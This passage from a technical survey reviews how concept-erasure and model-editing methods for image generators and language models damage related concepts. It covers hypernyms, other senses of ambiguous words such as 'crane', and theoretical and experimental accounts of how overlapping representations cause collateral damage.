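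On SEE's category test, members of the removed category still appeared in 10% of pictures on average with HGSS, and in 1.6% when the category was animals. The average was 81% to 84% for the six weight edits. WordNet accounts for only part of this improvement. Semantic Surgery, the method that HGSS extends, doesn't use a taxonomy, and it already reduced the average to 30%. Adding only the WordNet step lowered it to 12%.

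The WordNet step also reduced the score for concepts that should stay from 31% to 21%. HGSS has a second component that protects the remaining objects, which brought the score back to 30%. The weight edits scored 53% to 67%, but on a preservation set built differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a method that damages most of the concepts it should keep may remove some vehicles through the same damage, rather than because they are vehicles.

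HGSS did worst on indoor (25%) and kitchen (19%). Dai and colleagues attribute this to their cautious rule for compound nouns, but that seems doubtful because only one of SEE's seven kitchen objects, the wine glass, has a compound name. The sports category has at least four, including "baseball bat" and "tennis racket", yet only 4% of its pictures survived. A simpler possibility is that WordNet doesn't list forks and spoons as kinds of kitchen, although several other SEE categories have similarly loose names.

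Brands raise a related problem. *DyME* (2025) arranges targets by brand, series and character, such as Disney, *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* and Mickey Mouse. It reports that more individual characters still appear in the output as the target widens from a character to a series and then to a brand. WordNet would be little help here, since its hypernym links mean "is a kind of" and a character isn't a kind of brand.

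### Moving a concept to a new category

Language-model studies have mostly changed a concept's membership in a category rather than removing the category. TAXI, a test by Powell and colleagues, has 976 edits and 11,120 multiple-choice questions covering 164 subjects in 41 categories. The categories belong to six broad groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. Each edit moves a subject to another category in the same group, such as reclassifying a cobra as a dog.

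They tested three editing methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Fine-tuning and ROME change the model's weights, while the third method adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog".

| | Gives the new category | Changes the properties that should change | Keeps the properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
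| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | – | 86% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model almost always called the cobra a dog, but its answers about barking and fetching were no better than chance (about 25%). As with "vehicle" and "car", the edit changed the label but little that depends on it.

When given the instruction in the prompt, with its weights unchanged, Llama 2 changed fewer than half of the properties it should have, even though people worked from the same instruction. Much of the gap between ROME and people may therefore come from Llama 2's weak reasoning about categories rather than from the edit, as Rodriguez and colleagues' results for unedited models also suggested.

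Powell and colleagues also compared common subjects, such as the Labrador, with rarer ones, such as the Pekingese. ROME changed the right properties for 40% of the common ones and 45% of the rarer ones. The common names appear about ten times as often in a large collection of training text, so the model has probably learned more facts about them that conflict with the edit. The gap is small, though, and nearly disappears when the prompt includes the instruction.

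### Redefining a category

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) changes the category instead of the member. Its dataset, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts with 8,767 instances, mostly drawn from DBpedia, a public database with a hierarchy of categories. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. If an edit redefines "publisher" as a very tall building, the model should stop classifying Victoria University Press as a publisher.

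Changing a concept's definition usually didn't change which instances the model counted as members. Across four methods and four language models, the share of instances that left their category never exceeded 36%. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 and Mistral reproduced the new definitions perfectly, but fewer than 1% of instances left their category. With ROME and MEMIT, 31% to 36% left on Llama 2 and 11% to 17% on Mistral. Putting the new definition in GPT-J's prompt made the model count more instances as members than before. Results were similar whether or not the new definition came from the same broad class as the old one.

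The right answer is less obvious here than in TAXI. A model may classify Victoria University Press by the word "Press" in its name, or by other facts about the company, and a new definition of "publisher" doesn't contradict either. A person might be unsure too. TAXI has human answers to settle such doubts, but in ConceptEdit people checked only the wording of the definitions. A low score therefore shows that the new definition had little effect on the members, but not how much effect it should have had.

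*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) also found that few instances changed when ROME edited Llama 2. As the number of edits grew, both the edits and the model's general abilities got worse faster when editing concepts than when editing single facts.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used ConceptEdit with newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*. But they list only the three usual measures of editing, none of which tests whether instances change with the edited concept. The published results for TAXI and for ConceptEdit's instances seem to come only from models released by 2023 with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Current models reason far better, so they might infer more of an edit's consequences.

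### Damage to broader concepts

Much less is known about damage to hypernyms, such as what happens to "dog" when an edit removes one breed. One reason is that the usual ImageNet classifiers have labels for more than a hundred breeds of dog but none for "dog", so a study that relies on them has no ready way to score a picture of a dog in general. SEE's list of concepts to keep after removing "cup" contains the other 78 objects and their variants but nothing broader. For language models, the only scores broken down by relation come from Mahan and colleagues' tool, whose lists of hypernyms are unreliable.

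The most direct evidence comes from removing many subtypes at once. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated pictures of broader concepts these belong to, such as "person" and "bird". In their examples, pictures of people got visibly worse as more celebrities were erased, and models edited with several of the methods could no longer produce a coherent person or bird.

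Tu and colleagues used the CLIP score, averaged over all the broader concepts. It ranged from 22.1 for one version of ESD to 26.1 for their own method, but these scores are hard to interpret because they give none for the unedited model. With MACE, the score fell from 26.6 after 10 objects were removed to 25.9 after 20. With their own method, it rose from 27.0 to 27.4. Removing more objects is very unlikely to have improved the broader concepts, so differences of this size may be partly noise, or may reflect a change in which broader concepts were tested.

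Their list of erased concepts includes the dalmatian, the only one under "dog", the Persian cat, the only one under "cat", and nine species under "bird". The average does not show whether losing one subtype matters as much as losing nine. Separate scores for "dog", "cat" and "bird" would show this, but they would not isolate the effect of erasing the dalmatian, because the same edit removed dozens of other concepts.

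Their method tries to protect the broader concept directly. It adds a product of two small matrices, AB, to a weight matrix W. It chooses B so that Bh is close to zero when h encodes a description of the broader concept, which gives

(W + AB)h ≈ Wh

Training then changes only A, so the signal for "bird" should stay nearly the same while the signals for individual species change. This raised the CLIP score for broader concepts from 25.2 to 26.2, but a version with a random, fixed B reached 26.1. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from constraining the edit rather than from the information about the hypernym.

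*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to the case of a single breed. It removes the golden retriever, treats 13 other breeds as one group to keep, and reports an FID score for dogs. Lower scores mean the generated pictures are closer to the reference pictures. The paper's new method, SAEParate, scored 112, and SAeUron scored 214. The gap suggests that methods for removing one breed can differ widely in how much they harm pictures of dogs in general. But FID doesn't show how many pictures were still recognisable as dogs, and removing golden retrievers should shift the score a little anyway.

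The choice of replacement also affects what a hypernym test measures. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) replaces each erased object with its immediate hypernym where a clear one exists. If "golden retriever" is replaced with "dog", a prompt for a golden retriever should produce some other kind of dog. This requires the model's concept of a dog to stay intact, whereas mapping the target to an empty prompt does not.

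### A test for hypernyms

An ordinary breed classifier could still supply the missing evidence. Testers would generate several hundred pictures for "a photo of a dog" before and after an edit to remove the English springer, then label each picture by breed. WordNet lists which of the classifier's labels are kinds of dog, so adding their probabilities together gives a score for "dog":

P(dog) = Σ P(breed)

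The individual breed labels show whether springers still appear. In an invented example with 500 pictures from each model, the results might look like this:

| Model | Dogs of any breed | English springers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 480 | 30 | – |
| Edit A | 480 | 0 | Other breeds have replaced the springers |
| Edit B | 450 | 0 | Collateral damage: fewer dogs overall |
| Edit C | 480 | 28 | Under-erasure: springers still appear |

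Testing only "dog" would make edits A and C look equally good, and testing only springers wouldn't distinguish A from B. The mix of other breeds also matters. If they replaced the springers in proportion to their original numbers, each would appear about 7% more often after edit A, because 480 pictures would be divided among breeds that used to share 450. If every replacement were a Labrador, the model would still draw dogs well but with less variety.

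The number of dogs would vary by chance by four or five between batches of 500 pictures, so detecting a smaller loss would require more pictures. The same test on "spaniel" should be more sensitive, because springers make up a larger share of spaniels than of dogs. Repeating the test after removing one, five and twenty breeds would show whether the damage that Tu and colleagues saw begins with the first removal or only builds up later.

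Another option is a classifier trained on both levels. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) studies image classifiers using pictures with two labels each, such as "Persian cat" and "cat", and scores the other subclasses of the same superclass separately. The goal is to stop a classifier from recognising Persian cats as cats, but the same kind of labels would suit a test of an image generator.

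*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) offers a design that testers could adapt for language models. Its dataset, TaxonomiGQA, repeats a question about a specific thing with each of that thing's hypernyms. Each version comes with four others that substitute a wrong concept. After removing "English springer", a tester could describe a scene with a dog in it and ask whether it contains a spaniel, a dog or an animal, then ask the same about a cat or a trombone. The wrong versions would show whether the model had started to answer yes to everything. Comparing the answers with the base model's at each level would show how far up the hierarchy the damage reached.

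## Effects on other senses of the same word

Hypernyms, hyponyms and siblings are close to the target in meaning, but another sense of the target's name usually isn't, even though it is spelled the same. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. The most specific hypernym these two senses share in WordNet is "whole", which covers both animals and machines. They are 14 links apart, with a Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.36. The bird's similarity to the heron, one of its siblings, is 0.92.

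If removing the bird sense of "crane" harms a model's knowledge of the machine more than its knowledge of herons, the edit has acted on the word rather than the meaning. No published study appears to have removed one sense of a word and measured the damage to another, although a few have come close.

### Separating the word from the meaning

A fair test specifies which sense of a word the editing method should remove. If the target is just "crane", losing both the bird and the machine would be a reasonable result. In one example, Xue and colleagues specify the sense by naming their target "Apple (fruit)", but they show only that pears and bananas survive the edit, not that Apple computers do.

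After the edit, the tester prompts the model for both senses, with and without the shared word:

| Sense | Prompt with "crane" | Prompt without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (target) | a crane wading in a marsh | a tall grey wading bird with a red crown |
| Machine | a crane on a building site | a tall machine lifting steel beams |

An edit that follows the word will harm both prompts with "crane" and spare the two descriptions. An edit that follows the meaning will harm both bird prompts and spare the machine. Adding siblings and unrelated controls gives each explanation its own pattern of damage:

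| What the edit follows | Machine called a "crane" | Heron | Unrelated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | Large drop | Same as control | Small drop |
| The meaning | Same as control | Large drop | Small drop |
| Both | Large drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| Neither (general damage) | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |

The controls should match the machine in word frequency and base-model score. Google Ngrams combines all the senses of a word, so the tester needs a separate frequency estimate for each. A rare sense may also be fragile, as the oboe was, so it is worth running the test in both directions.

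The words in a prompt that show which sense is meant can hide damage. Even if the word "crane" had no effect on a model's output, the model might still produce a crane in a picture of a building site. Testers can check for this by prompting both models with "a building site" alone and counting the cranes in the pictures.

Evaluators also need to check which sense the base model draws. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023) reports that changing "a photo of a bat" to "a photo of a bat and a ball" shifts the pictures towards the other kind of bat. Sometimes an image generator draws both senses in one picture, which *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) set out to explain. For "crane", it is therefore safer to label each picture "machine", "bird", "both" or "neither" than to score it as right or wrong. If the edit was meant to remove the bird, it has worked when the base model draws both and the edited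 model draws only the machine.

*Schrödinger's Bat* also gives some reason to think that an edit could remove one sense alone. Its explanation treats the representation of an ambiguous word as a sum, with a contribution from each meaning:

v("bat") ≈ v(animal) + v(club)

Adjusting these contributions made the model draw the chosen sense much more often, even when it had rarely done so before. If "crane" works the same way, an edit could subtract the bird's contribution and leave the machine's. Replacing the whole vector with the vector for an empty prompt would remove both.

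### Cranes and chickens

Most speakers probably treat the bird and the machine called "crane" as unrelated, but the bird and the meat called "chicken" are clearly related. If an edit removes the bird, it is unclear whether it should also affect pictures of roast chicken. A model retrained without live chickens could probably still draw roast chicken, but that might not satisfy a developer who wanted every chicken gone. If the edit does make pictures of the meat worse, the cause could be either the shared word or the shared meaning. A single average over words like "crane" and "chicken" would therefore be hard to interpret.

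Human ratings can show how closely two senses of a word are related. For *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) asked 77 people to compare uses of a word in two sentences, on a scale from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median rating for different senses was 0 for homonyms and 2 for polysemous words. Polysemous words varied a lot in how closely their senses were related. The senses in "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" are closely related, but those in "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere" are much less so.

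A tester could use this variation to estimate both effects at once:

extra drop = a + b × relatedness

The extra drop is the loss on the other sense minus the loss on its control. The constant a estimates the damage from sharing a word when the meanings are unrelated, and b estimates how much the damage grows as the meanings get closer. We should see a large a and a b close to zero if edits affect every sense of a word regardless of meaning, but an a close to zero and a positive b if they affect senses according to how similar their meanings are.

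Distances from a language model may not be a good substitute for the ratings. Trott and Bergen found that distances from two early models, BERT and ELMo, together explained 37% of the variation in people's ratings. Two facts alone, whether the senses were the same and whether the word was a homonym or polysemous, explained 66%. Current models might do better, but the circularity objection would still apply.

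### Where to find the sentences

RAW-C could also supply many of the test items. It has 112 words, which Trott and Bergen classified using two dictionaries as 38 homonyms and 74 polysemous words. Each word appears in four short sentences, two for each sense, which usually differ by a single word. The sentences for "bat" are "He saw a fruit bat" and three others that replace "fruit" with "furry", "wooden" or "baseball". Because the sentences are so similar, effects of wording are unlikely to be mistaken for differences between senses. The dataset also includes people's estimates of which sense is more common, which would help in choosing controls.

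Only the nouns suit most language models, because these models read from left to right and need the clue to come before the ambiguous word. It does in "fruit bat", but in "broke the promise" it comes after the verb. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) therefore kept only the nouns when it used RAW-C to study the Pythia family of language models. Its counts of sentence pairs imply 31 homonyms and 53 polysemous nouns, which is enough for a first study.

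The items would still need some work. "He saw a wooden bat" has no right or wrong answer, so someone testing a language model would have to add a question, such as what the bat is for. Some phrases, such as "a fruit bat", are already usable prompts for an image generator, but others, such as "a hostile atmosphere", are hard to depict.

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduces a larger source, the Word-in-Context dataset, built from example sentences in WordNet and two other dictionaries. It has 7,466 pairs of sentences that share a noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word means the same thing in both. One pair mentions trash on the bed of a river and a glass of water next to someone's bed. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were very close in WordNet. People judged 80% of a sample of the remaining pairs correctly, but only 57% of a sample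 of the removed ones. Testers who use the filtered dataset would therefore avoid many of WordNet's overly fine distinctions.

*WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out, however, that WiC doesn't come with a list of senses. Its labels record whether two uses of a word match, but not which sense either one has, so a tester would have to link each sentence to a synset before choosing a target. The matching task is also a weak measure of damage, because a model that had lost all information about the bird could still correctly classify the two uses of "crane" as different.

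### Evidence from image generators

Some of the closest evidence concerns Mario, the video-game character. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a keyword is a poor way to specify a target because people can describe the same thing without it, and because its representation overlaps with those of other concepts, so removing "man" also affects "woman". They instead train on the target's name in varied contexts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving". They added this to five existing erasure methods for Stable Diffusion and tested it on celebrities, objects, nudity, one artist's style and Mario.

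Some prompts named Mario, while others only described a short Italian plumber with a red hat and a thick moustache, in Nintendo's style. A model that interprets images rated how much each picture looked like Mario, and the table gives the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The "named" columns average the ratings across four levels of prompt complexity.

| Method | Named, keyword edit | Named, varied contexts | Described, keyword edit | Described, varied contexts |
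|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 7.7 | 12.1 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 2.1 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| AP | 6.0 | 2.3 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 9.9 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

After the keyword edits with UCE, ESD and AP, Mario mostly disappeared when the prompt named him but often still appeared when it only described him. These edits seem to have acted largely on the name. ACE removed him almost completely with both kinds of prompt.

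Varied contexts reduced the resemblance for described prompts with AP and AGE but increased it with UCE, ESD and ACE. They likely didn't help reliably because the training contexts still contained Mario's name, so the edit covered more situations but not other ways to describe him.

The effect on other concepts was also mixed. When Pham and colleagues removed ten celebrities at once, varied contexts raised the resemblance score for 15 other celebrities from 15.0 to 51.2 with AP and from 31.7 to 46.2 with ESD, but lowered it from 31.4 to 24.4 with UCE. After removing Mario, they checked ten other characters, including Batman and Sonic, but no other people called Mario, such as the racing driver Mario Andretti. The results therefore don't show whether the edit damaged other uses of the name.

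The method could still be useful for ambiguous words, because context can specify a sense. An editor could train on text about cranes wading in a marsh and cranes flying over a lake, and a tester could compare the result with an edit that used only the word "crane". If the contexts help, the edit trained on them should do less damage to the machine sense of the word.

The reverse test uses synonyms, which change the word but keep the meaning. Bui and colleagues found that UCE and ESD still removed their targets well when the prompts used synonyms. This suggests that the edits affected more than the exact name, but many synonyms share words, as "trash truck" and "garbage truck" do.

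An edit can also make a model switch from one reading of a name to another. In Thakral and colleagues' experiments, a model produced a girl instead of the flower called a black-eyed Susan. The flower and the girl aren't two dictionary senses of one word, but an edited model might similarly produce a construction crane when prompted for the bird, or the reverse.

### Evidence from language models

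Translation also separates words from meaning. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) used ROME to edit facts in Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model gave the new answer 81% to 86% of the time when they made and tested an edit in the same language (German, Spanish, Italian or French), but only 47% to 57% of the time when they made the edit in English and tested it in one of those languages.

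The edits therefore seem partly tied to the language of the original statement. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and would mark a correct answer in English as wrong. The results also concern under-erasure more than collateral damage. An edit that doesn't carry over to a translation might still harm another sense of the same English word.

*ConceptGuard* (2026) comes closer to testing two uses of one word. It pairs harmful uses of a concept, which the model should forget, with harmless uses it should retain. For example, cybersecurity techniques can be used for attacks or for teaching. This tests whether unlearning can depend on context, but the word has the same meaning in both uses.

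Research on unedited models suggests that an edit's effect on other senses might depend on which layer it changes. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small on 1,112 pairs from WiC, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. When a word's meaning changed, the strongest feature changed more often in deeper layers. An edit to an early layer might therefore act before the model has separated the two senses of "crane". Nobody appears to have tested this by editing different layers and measuring the damage to each sense.

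### False neighbours

Ambiguous names can also distort tests of other relations. When Rinberg and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the nearest neighbours of Agent Orange, the herbicide used by the US military, the closest article was about an album with the same name. The top seven also included articles about blood oranges and the colour orange. Agent Orange is also the name of a punk band, so articles about music can get mixed with articles about chemical weapons.

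On a damage curve, the album would count as the herbicide's nearest neighbour. If an edit left the album intact, the average damage near the target would look too small. If the edit damaged the album because of the shared name, the result would look like damage to a related topic.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that false neighbours also contribute to the "bomb-next-door" gap, and give the example of "mole", which is a unit in chemistry and an animal in zoology. The contribution is probably small, because surprising matches of any kind made up fewer than 1% of cases in their manual review, and many of the biology topics are technical terms with only one sense.

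A test built around everyday words would have more of these problems. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonyms and as many as 84% are polysemous. Testers can check each list of neighbours for items that share a word with the target and put those that use a different sense in a separate group. The album would then no longer distort the damage curve, and it could help show whether the edit had spread to other senses of the name.

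## Why edits damage related concepts

Concepts in a model share weights, so changing weights to remove one concept also changes the output for other concepts that use them. Dolgova and Stich prove for simple models that the size of this change depends on how much the concepts' internal representations overlap.

### Deleting one example

Linear regression predicts a number y from an example's features, a vector x, by taking the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩ with a vector of weights θ. The error on an example is r = ⟨θ, x⟩ − y. Suppose an editor removes one training example, x_f, by gradient ascent, which makes the squared error on that example larger. Each step of size η changes the weights to

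θ + 2η × r_f × x_f

The weights move only in the direction of x_f. For an example x_q that the model should keep, the error therefore becomes

r_q + 2η × r_f × ⟨x_q, x_f⟩

If the two vectors are at right angles, the inner product is zero and nothing happens to x_q. Otherwise, x_q takes on part of the growing error. To find the average harm, Dolgova and Stich square the final error and average it over the noise in the training data. With plenty of data, the original errors on two different examples are almost unrelated, so the terms that multiply them nearly cancel out. This leaves

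extra loss on x_q ≈ ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² × c × σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The factor c depends on the deleted example and on the number and size of the steps, but not on x_q. The comparison is with retraining, though with this much data retraining without one example hardly changes the model.

When both vectors have length one, the inner product is their cosine similarity. For five steps of size 0.1, c is about 2.2, which gives these values:

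| Cosine with the deleted example | Cosine squared | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.42σ² |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02σ² |

The first example is eight times as similar to the deleted example as the last one is, but its damage is 64 times as large. Damage can therefore be concentrated near the target, as in NetFive, even if similarity declines gradually. Squaring also removes the sign, so an example with a cosine of −0.8 is damaged as much as one with a cosine of 0.8.

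The inner product is symmetric, like the taxonomy measures, so it can't explain NetFive's asymmetry by itself. The asymmetry could come from c, which can differ between targets.

### Deleting many examples

Dolgova and Stich's next result covers *random labelling*, in which the editor trains a classifier on the deleted examples with labels chosen by coin toss. This training moves the weights only within the space that the deleted examples span, meaning all the vectors that anyone could make by scaling and adding them. Every kept example has a part inside that space, its *projection*, and a part at right angles to it. The random labels disturb only the first part. (Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, adds a separate change.)

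A kept example's similarity to each deleted example can therefore understate its risk of damage. Suppose two deleted examples are at right angles to each other, and a kept example has a cosine of 0.7 with both. Its projection onto the plane they span has √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99, of its original length, so nearly all of it is exposed to the edit. Similarly, removing several dog breeds together could harm another breed more than its similarity to any one of them would suggest. A damage curve that uses only the distance to the nearest target would not show this effect.

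Editors usually try to limit the harm by also training on kept data. In the theory, if this training covers all the kept examples and runs long enough, the model scores them exactly as a retrained model would. It can still score new examples near the deleted ones incorrectly, because the coin tosses have pushed the deleted examples' scores to zero, and a new example that resembles both deleted and kept examples gets a mixture of their scores.

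Suppose a retrained classifier gives a kept picture of a Clumber spaniel a score of 2 for "spaniel". It gives a deleted picture of a springer 1.2, because the two look alike. A new picture with features halfway between them would score 1.6. After random labelling with retain training, the Clumber still scores 2 but the springer scores 0, so the new picture scores only 1. A tester who reused the Clumber pictures from the retain set would find no damage, so the preservation set needs new examples, even of concepts that the training protected.

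### Checks on image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich first checked these predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed the digit 9 from a classifier, using either gradient ascent or random labels, and compared the result with retraining. With both methods, digits closer to 9 in the classifier's representations lost more accuracy, though this is a rough check because only nine digits remained.

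In their larger test, they deleted half the couch pictures from a classifier's training data. The classifier recognises 100 kinds of object, so couches barely affect its overall accuracy.

| | All kept pictures | Kept couches | New couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 73.2% |
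| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 53.4% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on the kept pictures overall and by 33.1 points on the kept couches. Random labelling fits the theory less well, since the edited model recognised new couches about as well as a retrained model did. But the edited model also still recognised far too many of the deleted couches, so incomplete removal may have hidden some of the damage.

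The last row shows a test of their explanation that much of the harm comes from the coin-toss labels, which are nothing like the answers a retrained model would give. They trained a small "teacher" classifier on the 1,000 kept pictures most similar to the deleted ones and used its answers to label the deleted pictures. This nearly eliminated the loss on kept couches. When they trained the teacher on randomly chosen pictures instead, the edited model recognised only 20.0% of the deleted couches and 37.6% of new ones. The explanation also fits Bui and colleagues' finding that the best replacement for an erased concept is a closely related one.

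Dolgova and Stich also describe a method that takes little compute to find which related concepts are vulnerable before the real edit. They apply one step of gradient ascent to a copy of the model, then measure how much accuracy falls in each band of similarity. Testers could use the same method to decide where a preservation set needs the most items.

### Separating biology from everything else

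The studies of overlap in language models and image generators are mostly correlational. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, "dog" overlapped with its neighbours more than "castle" did, but dogs and castles differ in many other ways. A causal test has to change the overlap while keeping the target the same.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did this with six language models of 254 million parameters each, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a few of the weights in each layer for biology. In special training steps, biology articles updated only the reserved weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles without those weights. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. The special steps made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model.

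Three measures confirmed that biology became more separate from other subjects as this share grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from every model with three unlearning methods and compared how much this damaged other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. They measured both forgetting and damage by the rise in the model's error when it predicts text.

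- With WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent that also trains on retained text, the most separated models paid about a quarter of the cost that the ordinary model paid.
- With RMU, the cost was again about four times lower, although RMU did little damage to any of the models.
- With WDR, which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values, the cost was only 1.3 times lower, and the error bars overlapped.

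The unlearning methods did not train on medicine, chemistry or environmental science, but they damaged knowledge of these subjects more than knowledge of distant ones. More separation also reduced this damage with WGA and WDR, but the results for RMU were unclear.

This is the best evidence so far that overlap causes collateral damage in language models. It isn't conclusive because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the special training may have changed more than the overlap. It also concentrated biology in a small set of weights, which might make biology easier to remove regardless of overlap. And because the experiment separated a whole school subject, it can't show whether separating one bird from another would help as much.

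### Parents and children as directions

If overlap causes damage, a taxonomy is useful for choosing test items only when concepts that are close in it also overlap inside the model. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how the language models Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B represent WordNet's hierarchy. For each concept, they looked for a vector whose inner product is the same with every word for a member of the concept and zero with all other words.

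Their central claim is that a parent's vector is at right angles to the step from parent to child. In symbols,

bird = animal + step, with ⟨animal, step⟩ = 0

The reasoning is that making a model more likely to mention an animal shouldn't change the odds that the animal is a bird rather than a mammal. In one test, adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to Gemma's final representation raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. The change varied across individual word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

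Park and colleagues didn't edit any concepts out of a model, but their geometry makes a clear prediction about what would happen. Suppose "animal" and the steps to "bird" and "mammal" all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. An edit that removes a direction from the model's activations then has these effects:

| What the edit removes | Bird | Animal | Mammal |
|---|---|---|---|
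| Only the step from "animal" to "bird" | Becomes a plain "animal" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The whole "bird" direction | Disappears | Keeps half of its original strength | Loses half of its "animal" part |

Removing only the step would leave the hypernym and the siblings intact. Removing the whole direction would damage both, because "bird" contains "animal". The share lost is

‖parent‖² / (‖parent‖² + ‖step‖²)

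This share grows further down the taxonomy if each level adds a step of similar length. If two concepts have four equal parts in common and differ in a fifth, removing one concept would remove four-fifths of what they share. This might help explain why removing one breed of dog damages the others so much, although the evidence on breeds comes from image generators. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of removal directly.

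### Right angles by chance

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that these right angles may carry little information about meaning. They found much the same geometry when they repeated the analysis with categories of random words, and also with untrained word vectors. "Joy" was at right angles to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

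*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives two reasons why word vectors can be nearly at right angles. First, the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is only 0.02 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. Second, Park and colleagues whiten the space before they measure angles, and this rescaling tends to push word vectors towards right angles.

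Suppose the words "lamp", "otter" and "Tuesday" have vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and the average of the three represents a meaningless category. The category's inner product with "otter" is 1/3, and so is its inner product with itself. The vector from the category to "otter" is therefore exactly at right angles to the category, as the theory requires for a hierarchy such as "animal" and "bird".

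Park and colleagues addressed part of this objection with controls. They shuffled the vectors among the words, and estimated parents and children from separately drawn samples of words. The right angles remained with the real vectors but not with the shuffled ones, where the cosine was around −0.2. Siblings also had similar vectors only before the shuffle.

The similarity between siblings matters more for spillover than the right angles do, and random geometry doesn't explain that similarity. The right angles matter mainly to an editor who wants to remove only the step. Even for that purpose, the evidence covers only the model's last layer, whereas ROME and many other methods edit earlier layers.

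### How a hierarchy forms

Language models aren't given a taxonomy, so any shared part must come from their training text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes it to which words occur together. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested how it develops. They invented eight things with made-up names and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, where things on the same branch shared made-up properties. They then continued training existing language models on ordinary text, with 2% to 4% of it replaced by sentences that discussed these things without mentioning a category.

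The models nevertheless learned the categories. When the text gave a new property to one thing, the models also assigned it a higher probability for that thing's sibling than for things on other branches. This difference disappeared when the text omitted the sentences about shared properties. After the extra training, but not before it, a clustering program could recover the whole tree from the internal representations of OLMo 2, a model with a billion parameters.

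The learned tree faded once the sentences stopped appearing in training, and training on a different grouping of the same names replaced it. With the same amount of text, larger models transferred properties to siblings less than smaller ones did. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models have enough capacity to memorise each fact separately.

These experiments add facts rather than remove them, so they don't measure collateral damage. They do suggest that the concepts a model treats as siblings are those that share properties in its training text, which may not be the siblings listed in WordNet. For some concepts, feature norms might capture those shared properties better than WordNet does. If the result for larger models extends to removal, damage to siblings could depend on model size, so a test on a small model might not predict the damage in a large one.

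### Keeping an edit at right angles

Some methods use right angles deliberately. *HOSE* (Hierarchical Orthogonal Subspace Erasure; Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion, the same matrices that TIME and UCE change. Its hierarchy consists of the image generator's layers rather than word meanings. Some layers handle textures and edges, while others handle more abstract content. HOSE adjusts how tightly it restricts the edit at each layer, and it has no list of hypernyms or siblings.

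For each layer, Wei and colleagues collect the encoded names of concepts to keep and find the directions in which these hardly vary. A matrix P discards everything else, so the edited weights are

W + ΔW × P

If n encodes a kept concept, Pn is close to zero and the signal for n hardly changes. HOSE reportedly cut harmful content by 80% compared with the unedited model, with some loss of picture quality.

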